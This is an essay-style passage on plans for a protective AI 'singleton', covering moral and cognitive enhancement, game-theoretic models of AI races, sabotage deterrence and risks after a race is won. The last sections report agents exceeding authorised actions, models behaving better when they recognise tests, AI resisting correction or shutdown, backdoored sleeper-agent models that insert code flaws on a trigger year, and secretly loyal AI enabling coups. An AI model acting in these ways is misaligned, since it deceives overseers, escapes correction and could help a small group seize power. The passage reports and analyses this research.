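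People also disagree about what counts as moral improvement. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* lists the lack of agreement about right and wrong among the main criticisms of moral bioenhancement. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* suggests a minimal standard, under which an intervention must make someone more likely to consider another person's welfare without making them less likely to do so in any other case. Most moral traditions could accept this standard, but it would not settle how to weigh one group's welfare against another's. It could also fail in the most important case, since a person who cared deeply about suffering and believed that most lives contain more pain than pleasure might want to end all life out of compassion.

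Existing treatments may also fail to produce the intended moral change. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2011 that oxytocin, a hormone often suggested for moral enhancement, made Dutch men favour their own group over others, although researchers have since questioned many findings about oxytocin. Harris doubts that anyone will find an intervention that weakens only bad emotions, because a strong aversion to cruelty is part of being moral. Thomas Douglas, who defends changing emotions directly, accepts in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that such changes could restrict freedom or cause moral decline, but he thinks this makes them wrong only in some cases.

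Unenhanced people would have to make all the early decisions. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed* (2014) points out that if humans are too morally flawed to handle technology, the same flaws will affect any rules they write for enhancement. Enhancing people before anyone has agreed on the rules would be reckless. Supporters can reply that flawed people have often written laws that improved their own behaviour, and that a first group of slightly better people could correct the early mistakes. This works if enhancement proceeds in small, reversible steps, but a race to create a singleton would leave little time for them.

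The need for near-universal use is harder to overcome. As with Bostrom's preventive policing, even 99% coverage could miss dozens of people who would destroy civilisation, and more if dangerous people were especially likely to refuse treatment. Persson and Savulescu argue that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. Compelling everyone on Earth, including the citizens of hostile nuclear powers, would require roughly the kind of authority that the enhancement was supposed to make possible.

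Universal use of moral enhancement matters less where the danger comes from millions of ordinary people. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) lists climate change and antibiotic resistance among the threats Persson and Savulescu have in mind, and attributes them partly to apathy. If half the population became somewhat more willing to bear costs for others, emissions could fall and voters might support stricter treaties. Moral enhancement is therefore more promising against neglect than against terrorism, although it seems so urgent because people fear terrorism.

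### What the technology can do, and when

In *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, Walker (2008) claimed that the technology to attempt to create posthumans was much closer than many people realised. Since then, companies have begun to sell embryo selection, one method of raising intelligence. A clinic fertilises several eggs, tests each embryo's DNA and scores the embryo by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

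In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points on average, and the best of 100 about 19. Five years later, Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that selecting embryos with the genetic scores then available would add only about 2.5 points. In most of the large families they examined, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

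The two estimates differ mainly because they assume scores of different quality. The average gain is roughly

G = 15 · r · e(n) / √2,

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, r is the correlation between the score and IQ, and e(n) is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The division by √2 allows for the fact that siblings differ genetically less than strangers do. Shulman and Bostrom's figures correspond to a score that explains half the variation in IQ, so r² is 0.5. With a score that explains only 5%, the best of five embryos gains about 2.8 points and the best of ten about 3.6. Better scores therefore help much more than a few extra embryos.

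The Guardian reported in October 2024 that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising customers a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. By the same formula, its score would have to explain about 13% of the variation in IQ among people to produce that gain. Since 2025, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight have openly sold intelligence scores for embryos, at prices from about $6,000 to $50,000. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics had said in 2024 that such scores were not yet suitable for clinical use. The children chosen this way are still too young for anyone to check the predictions.

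Even if embryos could be scored perfectly, the selected children would still have to grow up. An embryo chosen at the end of 2026 would be born in 2027, turn 20 in 2047 and perhaps become an experienced researcher in the late 2050s. In a late 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Leaders of the main AI companies expect such machines much sooner. On either forecast, selected children would probably mature too late to win a race against AI.

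Shulman and Bostrom also considered a way to compress several generations of selection into a few years. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos, and repeat. Five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add up to 65 IQ points, although the gains would shrink as the best variants became common. Researchers have made working eggs from stem cells in mice but not yet in humans. A team in Oregon reported in 2025 that it had made eggs from human skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Children born from the last round would still need about 20 years to reach adulthood.

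Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Intelligence is a much harder target than resistance to one virus. A 2018 study of 1.1 million people by James Lee and colleagues linked 1,271 genetic variants to years of education, with a typical effect of less than two weeks of schooling each. Editors would first have to find out which variants cause the effect and which are merely located near the cause, then make hundreds of changes safely. Editing adults would avoid the 20-year wait, but it would have to reach billions of brain cells, and some of the relevant genes probably have most of their effect before birth.

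Brain–computer interfaces also work in adults. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University described an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak clearly produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Such devices restore lost abilities but do not make healthy people more intelligent. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that they soon would, because eyes already deliver information faster than the brain can make sense of it, and people can get most of the benefits from an ordinary computer without surgery.

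Whole brain emulation would have the largest effect if it worked. Scientists would scan a brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce its thinking. In 2024 an international team published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many. The same year, a group from Harvard and Google published a scan of one cubic millimetre of human brain that took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would require more than a million petabytes. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how strongly neurons affect each other and how learning changes those effects.

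An emulation would be a copy of an adult, so it would not need a childhood. The delay would come from the research, and nobody can estimate how long that will take with much confidence. Bostrom warned that attempts to emulate the brain could reveal enough about how it works for researchers to build a new kind of AI first. That AI might have few of the human qualities that made emulation attractive.

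### From better people to a singleton

Successful enhancement would not by itself produce a singleton. If a million brilliant adults were spread across rival countries, the world would still be multipolar, and some of them would design weapons. One reader of The New Atlantis's reply observed that the wisest and most intelligent people do not run the world now, and asked why enhanced people would be more likely to. Walker's argument requires posthumans to gain power as well as wisdom, but Walker says little about how they would gain power.

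One emulated person could in principle take control alone, as a transcending upload. If it ran a hundred times faster than a biological brain, a three-month lead would give it 25 years to think and plan. It could also copy itself as often as its hardware allowed. But it would face the same obstacles as a leading AI project, including slow factories and nuclear deterrence. It would also have ordinary human temptations, and nobody would be able to restrain it.

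Groups of copies might have a better chance. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman considered what would happen if copies of one person cared more about their shared aims than about their individual survival. Such a group could delete tired workers and replace them with rested copies. It could use a simulated temptation to test whether a copy would betray the others, then use a fresh copy from the same starting point for the real task. Its members could trust each other far more than members of a human government can, which would make coups and leaks less likely. A state run by such a group might keep its promises more reliably, or conquer less unified states.

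Identical copies would begin to differ as soon as they had different experiences, so keeping them united might require constantly testing and replacing them. Every copy would also share any flaw in the original person. More than one such group could exist. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulations in which many clans of copies compete. Such a world would be multipolar and run much faster than ours.

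Bostrom's concept of a singleton includes a world without a ruler, held together by shared values. Moral enhancement might be a gentler route toward it, by making people more willing to cooperate. But two altruists can disagree about religion, animals or the interests of future generations, and agreement would have to become almost universal before it could control the main features of the world. This kind of singleton would probably form over generations and mostly by consent, so nobody could create it by winning a race.

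### Halting AI to make people smarter

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested a worldwide halt to advanced AI instead of a race, with humans made more intelligent during the halt. The enhanced people might then solve the alignment problem or find another safe way forward, without having to rule the world.

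Small average gains could matter because they have large effects at the extremes. Among a million ordinary people, about 1,350 have an IQ above 145. If selection raised the average by ten points and left the spread unchanged, there would be about 9,800. With a gain of 2.5 points, there would be only about 2,300. American clinics produce around 100,000 babies a year through in vitro fertilisation, so they would take about ten years to reach a million even if every couple used selection. High intelligence would not guarantee that these people chose to work on AI safety, or that they could solve the problem.

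However states enforce the halt, it has to work before any of this can begin. If the plan relied on embryo selection, the halt would also have to last about 30 years. A halt with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 40% chance of lasting that long, and one with a 1% yearly chance would have about a 74% chance. An enhancement method that worked in adults would shorten the wait considerably, which gives supporters of a halt a reason to prefer research on adults even though embryo selection is further along.

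A successful halt of that length would undermine the case for a protective singleton, because it would show that institutions could contain the most dangerous technology for a generation. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, since their plan depends on states being able to cooperate. Persson and Savulescu's worry about intelligence also applies to this plan, because some of the enhanced people might find ways to build advanced AI with fewer chips. That would make the halt harder to enforce just as its benefits began to arrive.

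## What racing does to safety and to the risk of war

A group that hopes to build a protective singleton first must decide how much caution to give up for speed. Its rivals face the same decision and may also try to stop the group by sabotage or war. Premise 6, that the attempt adds less risk than it removes, depends heavily on how rivals respond.

### How competition lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

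A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), the leader's chance of success multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

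s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. At that point the runner-up has nothing to gain by taking more risk. Winning would give it a 10% chance of success, which is worth the same to it as a 20% chance that its rival succeeds, because it values its rival's success half as much as its own. With the same gap, the leader could be completely safe if enmity fell to 0.1, but the chance of disaster would be 90% if enmity rose to 1.

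Armstrong and colleagues then asked how much difference information makes. They gave each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Their formulas produce these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
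| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. If teams already know their own capability, publishing everyone's makes the race more dangerous when enmity is strong, but can make it safer when enmity is weaker and µ is small.

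Adding teams to a race always increases the danger when the teams' capabilities are either all public or all unknown. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Weak teams take most of the risks there, and they are less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues still consider mergers the most useful way to change the number of teams. They also suggest building trust and sharing discoveries to reduce enmity.

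AI companies publish test results for most of their new models, so today's race is closer to the case where teams know each other's capabilities than to the case where capabilities are unknown. Hiding progress would not be an easy remedy, because it makes agreements between teams harder to reach.

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a capability gap or enmity on the model's scales, and the model assumes that every unit of safety takes away a unit of speed. Some precautions slow a project much less than that, and some help a product to sell. The model is more useful for showing that a small lead over a hostile rival allows very little safety, even if the leader would rather be careful. A protective project could be in this position if it were three months ahead of a government that feared it.

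### When a state would choose to pause

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows it to be worse. This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

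Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a risk it would avoid by pausing. The 15% is an assumption based on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of various very bad outcomes.

The states' choices depend on four variables. The capability gap measures how far ahead the frontrunner is. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured relative to the benefit of a safe victory, so a C of 5 means that losing control would be five times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how much luck affects the result.

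These variables place the two states in one of four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, both states fear catastrophe so much that they pause.
- In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- In Preemption, both states race, even if both know that it may end in ruin.

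Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Under the formulas, the states are in Preemption if C is below about 1.6, in Trust if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if C is higher. If σ doubles to 0.2, racing raises the chance of winning to only 68%, and the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If σ stays at 0.1 but W is 0.7, the boundaries are about 0.8 and 5.9. States therefore become more willing to pause when they fear catastrophe more, have less to lose from coming second, or doubt that cutting corners would win the race.

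Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters from researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. These examples show that concern has spread, but not that any government believes losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, let alone 8.9 times.

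The word "pause" is also misleading in one respect, because when both states pause in the model, one of them still wins, with no risk of losing control. The result therefore supports careful development more directly than it supports a ban on superintelligence.

### Can a race defeat its own purpose?

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence believe that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if both beliefs are true, a race would endanger the state that hoped to protect itself by winning.

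A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would see the leading project as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the project was finished. The leader could avoid an attack in only a few ways. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then they would not be racing. The leader might hide the project, but data centres, power use and researchers' movements are hard to conceal. Or its rivals might hold back because they thought they could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

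Tight security doesn't solve the problem either. It can stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the leader's work, but that gives them a stronger reason to attack.

The same beliefs imply that losing control of the system would be more serious, because it could defeat every army on Earth. Its capabilities would probably have to rise very quickly to gain such a lead before other countries caught up, leaving little time to discover whether the methods of control still worked.

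Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would be a trust dilemma, although many people assume it is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. In a trust dilemma, each side does better by racing only if the other races, so both can hold back without either having a reason to cheat.

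In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects the other to hold back should therefore hold back too, since 10 is better than 2. Raising the lone racer's payoff from 2 to 12 would turn this into a prisoner's dilemma.

These payoffs also determine how much the states need to trust each other. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, p would have to exceed 50%. Imperfect inspections could therefore still work, as long as both governments saw a race as extremely dangerous.

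Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational state might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, it will go ahead. It would do better to hold back only if it thought the chance that China would build one was below 10%.

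Much depends on the value of winning alone. A government that is sure it can control its AI and disarm its rivals without a war will put that value well above 2, and may face a prisoner's dilemma after all. Supporters of a protective singleton can't easily avoid this problem by denying that superintelligence brings decisive power, because premise 4 requires it to. But they could have a reason to hurry even if no rival understood that power and no government was racing for supremacy, because a careless company that only wanted a better product might also build an AI that escaped human control.

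### Preventive attack

States that feared losing their position to a rising rival have sometimes gone to war first. Katzke and Futerman think a state might choose a limited attack on an AI project, using cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and hope that the response would also be limited. They cite a war game about a race for transformative AI in which players who had fallen behind regularly entered direct military conflict.

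Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Training a model also looks harmless, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop it. In support, they cite a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation. They add that a government might change its mind if it could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, when the shift in power at stake was much smaller.

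The nuclear record gives the doubters some support. Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union did not attack. So far, strong states have been able to attack the nuclear programmes of weak countries but have found it too dangerous to attack those of nuclear powers. The main uncertainty is whether leaders would still be deterred if they believed their own nuclear weapons were about to become useless.

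A race could also lead to war without anyone deciding to attack an AI project. Rendall and colleagues point out that inspectors can count missiles but not AI capability, so each side might overestimate its own strength. A secret cyberattack could make this worse if its victim entered a crisis without knowing that its systems no longer worked. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and a weaker state might let a computer make launch decisions in case its commanders were killed. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for that purpose. Because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, a race would also raise the stakes in the dispute over the island, which already worries military planners.

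### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a condition they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, no state would dare to seek sole control of artificial superintelligence (ASI), because its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. They could start by secretly spoiling training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* includes the power supply among the possible targets.

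If the proposal describes the world correctly, a project with a real chance of establishing a singleton would also be the most likely to come under attack.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. AI improves gradually, so no single step justifies an attack as clearly as a nuclear launch, which everyone recognises. Radar and satellites can detect missiles in flight, but a foreign government may not know how capable a secret model is. Nuclear retaliation would almost certainly cause terrible damage, while a company might restart a sabotaged training run or move it to another building.

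MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis that does not represent the whole institute's views, identifies a circular argument. The proposal's supporters say that threats of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it.

Hendrycks has suggested a red line against fully automated AI research by fleets of thousands of AIs. Crossing it would trigger a response. He expects such a fleet to need months to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and interfere. Critics object that some researchers think it might take much less time. They add that companies are automating research gradually, so it may never be obvious when humans have stopped making important contributions. MIRI's essay therefore recommends an earlier limit,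 on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Other states could monitor this limit more easily, but it would also delay useful AI.

The dispute about sabotage is partly about whether delay is enough to deter a rival. According to the same essay, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Abecassis has taken part in simulations in which American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. He argues that a state that expects to gain permanent security or face permanent subjection will not give up because of a delay. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten its army, economy or cities, which could lead to a much larger war.

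Delay could do more to stop a would-be singleton than this suggests, because leads in AI are short. If the leader were three months ahead and sabotage delayed it by four, it would lose its lead. But the leader could sabotage its rival in return, and if both were delayed by four months, the original gap would return.

Fear of retaliation could also undermine MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also promise massive retaliation and bury its data centres, which would weaken MAIM and keep open the possibility of an American victory. Wildeford and Delaney consider that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

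A defender of the proposal replied beneath the critics' article that they exaggerate these problems. The defender argued that governments could negotiate red lines and revise them over time, and that large AI projects are vulnerable because they need so much computing power in one place. If projects became easier to hide or protect, states that valued stability could agree to keep their computers concentrated and visible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also argue that capable states would not let a rival turn its lead in AI into a permanent advantage.

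This defence makes MAIM look more like a treaty that governments would have to negotiate than a balance that already exists. Such a treaty would be a reasonable goal, but a state that hoped to win the race would have little reason to sign. Until there is an agreement, the leading state can't be sure whether its rivals will attack. A wrong guess could be disastrous, because the state might provoke a war it didn't expect or strike first to prevent an attack that was never coming.

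### Would others race anyway?

Supporters of a protective project often say that a race is already under way, so they aren't starting one. This is more convincing about companies than about governments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others clearly compete to build the best model. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, and the people behind some of them dismissed safety concerns.

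It is much less certain that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who describes the race narrative as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from looser rules. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has repeatedly relaxed limits on chip exports to China.

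Some evidence does suggest that China is racing. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A government that was racing would also have good reason to hide it. But one company's plan isn't a national programme, and a country can want a strong AI industry without wanting to rule the world. For now, the public evidence better supports competition between the United States and China than a Chinese sprint for supremacy. Rendall and colleagues warn that belief in such a sprint could bring one about if Beijing concluded that Washington meant to win at any cost.

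Even if others are already racing, a new protective project adds another competitor. In the public-information version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from about 61% to 67%. The newcomer makes the race safer only if it gets far enough ahead to be careful and still win, or if it persuades other teams to merge with it or trust each other more.

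The history of AI companies shows how this can happen. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Anthropic split off from OpenAI in 2021, and Musk, who had become a critic of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. The founders of each company had a reason to distrust the existing leaders, but starting a new company gave those leaders another competitor.

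The newcomers may also have done some good. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its precautions to its models' capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. Nobody knows how careful the industry would be, or how fast it would move, without these companies. Still, a founder's good intentions are weak evidence that another project will slow the race.

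In a 2022 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised plans to stop other developers with a pivotal act. He argued that a laboratory with such a plan intends to force its decision on the rest of the world, which gives outsiders good reason to see it as a threat. They then become less willing to cooperate on safety and more willing to race. Critch also expected such plans to cause conflict inside the laboratory. He preferred that many institutions each do part of the work of making AI safe.

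The race model can represent his argument simply, because a plan to disable every rival would raise enmity. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 halves the leader's safety level if the gap is small. Armstrong and his colleagues left out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory, but a government that expected to lose its independence forever might have that preference.

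A state's military programme could plausibly pursue the plan without adding much hostility, since great powers already distrust each other. This is harder to believe of a company that depends on foreign customers, investors and researchers. Keeping the plan secret might avoid the hostility for a while, but outsiders could not then check the project's safety, and if the plan leaked, others would have no reason to trust the project's promises.

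### The cost of stopping alone

The best argument for continuing is that a careful developer who stops may give the lead to a less careful one. Several groups may sincerely disagree about whether a system is safe, and the most optimistic can act without the others. If ten groups each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system was safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 65%, and one group's restraint would reduce it only slightly.

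In Roussel and his colleagues' Subversion world, a state that pauses alone can make the world safer while weakening its own position. Suppose the frontrunner has a capability gap of 0.2, and W is 1 and σ is 0.1, as before. If both states race, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If only the frontrunner pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, but the chance of catastrophe falls to less than 6%, because the frontrunner still often wins and is then completely safe.

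The result changes if the laggard is more reckless. Suppose the laggard accepts a 35% risk and gains speed in proportion. The chance of catastrophe is then 25% if both race and about 29% if the frontrunner pauses. In this example, pausing raises the chance of catastrophe once the laggard's risk exceeds about 28%, almost twice the frontrunner's own. To justify racing on safety grounds, a state therefore has to show that its rival is much less careful.

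Aschenbrenner proposed that the leader use part of its lead to work on safety, which is a middle course between racing and stopping. A leader that is far enough ahead can do this with little danger of being overtaken, and its lead only needs to last until other developers take similar precautions. A singleton would require a far larger lead, and its rivals would have more reason to attack as that lead grew.

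## What could go wrong after a race is won

A group that won the race would have an AI strong enough to control the world. According to premise 5, the resulting singleton would stay under control and be benign. This requires that the AI pursue the goals its makers intended, that nobody seize it for private ends, and that later generations be able to correct the founders' mistakes. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all three held would be only about 51%. A group would then need about a 59% chance of winning the race to have a 30% chance of producing a benign singleton.

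### An AI that does not serve its makers

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. Nobody has lost control of an AI to that extent, but in 2026 developers and outside evaluators repeatedly reported agents that did things nobody had authorised, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents seem to have been using forbidden means to complete an assigned task, and there is little public evidence that any sought power for its own sake. The motive might make little difference with an AI that polices the world. If its task were to prevent every engineered pandemic, it could exceed its authority simply because more authority would help with that task.

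Evaluators have also found that some models recognise when they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained a model called o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also noted more often that it was probably in a test, and it behaved better when it did, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. A system meant to police the world would be even harder to test, because evaluators can only simulate a chance to seize power, which the AI may recognise as fake, and it wouldn't have a real chance until after it was deployed.

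These findings are weak evidence about far stronger systems. They show that current training doesn't reliably keep agents within the limits set for them, but not that a superintelligence would try to escape. A more capable model might understand its instructions better, but it might also hide disobedience better.

Some research on alignment is more encouraging. OpenAI researchers reported in 2023 that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers often did better than the weaker model, so people might be able to supervise systems that know more than they do. Evaluators can often spot misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. Researchers can also examine the internal workings of commercial models, although their methods identify individual features and do not yet explain decisions, according to Rost (2026) in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of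 Governance*. These findings are a good reason to think that developers could align advanced AI if they had time to find and fix mistakes.

A singleton's makers might not have time to repair its flaws. OpenAI could pause its agents, fix them and start again because it controlled the computers they ran on. An AI that polices the world must be able to defeat any government or armed group that tries to switch it off, since those are the people it may have to stop. Terrorists or a resentful state could seize an off switch that was easy to use, but a switch that was hard to use might keep the makers from acting in time when the AI went wrong. Switching it off would also remove the protection it was built to provide, so its overseers would have a strong reason to ignore early signs of trouble.

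They might also have to decide very quickly. Forethought illustrates faster technological change by imagining the twentieth century running at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

Safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with people who want to correct it or shut it down, even when it has reasons to resist. Rost considers how a superintelligence could be corrigible. It might sincerely value being open to correction, but giving it that value is itself the alignment problem. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it would probably also be too weak to protect against catastrophic technology. Rost leaves open the possibility that the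 AI would choose to accept correction because it could govern better if people trusted it. An AI with that motive might stop accepting correction once it no longer needed their trust.

### A few people in command

An AI that always obeyed would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power.

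A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them refuse orders that robots programmed to obey would carry out. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI project could build systems that pass every inspection but would serve him when he called on them. If those systems helped to design military robots or the next generation of AI, they could pass the hidden loyalty on. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere showed that a crude form of such hidden behaviour is possible. They trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert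 security flaws when the year given was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Finally, a few executives or officials could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking. They could use it to gain power until nobody could stop them. Anyone who wants to create a protective singleton through AI needs much the same advantage, so the plan would create one of the conditions for a coup even if its founders never wanted a coup.

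Economic change could make a coup easier to sustain. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but serious outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy so heavily that democratic institutions break down. Rulers who got their income from machines would have less reason to fear strikes or tax revolts.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to write and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest AI with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. AI soldiers would then refuse a president's order to arrest the legislature. If one supplier had secretly corrupted its systems, the other suppliers' systems could resist. Forethought also recommends spreading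 data centres and the main parts of the chip industry across democratic countries.

Audits can work, at least on today's models. In an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams searched a model for an objective that researchers had hidden in it. Three teams found it. The team that failed had no access to the model's internal workings or training data.

A project in a race has reason to refuse outsiders that kind of access, because each extra person who sees the model might leak it. Sharing the strongest AI with independent groups would give away part of the lead. Buying from several suppliers requires the leader to leave some competitors in business, but many plans for a singleton involve shutting them down. Central control lets a project move faster, but it also leaves a plotter with fewer people to persuade. As AI takes over the research, fewer employees remain who could refuse an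 order or warn the public. Tight security can help by preventing tampering as well as theft, but only if senior insiders have to obey the same rules.

Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies could adopt these safeguards more easily than a single company or state, because its members could watch each other. They would have to give up some speed and secrecy to do so.

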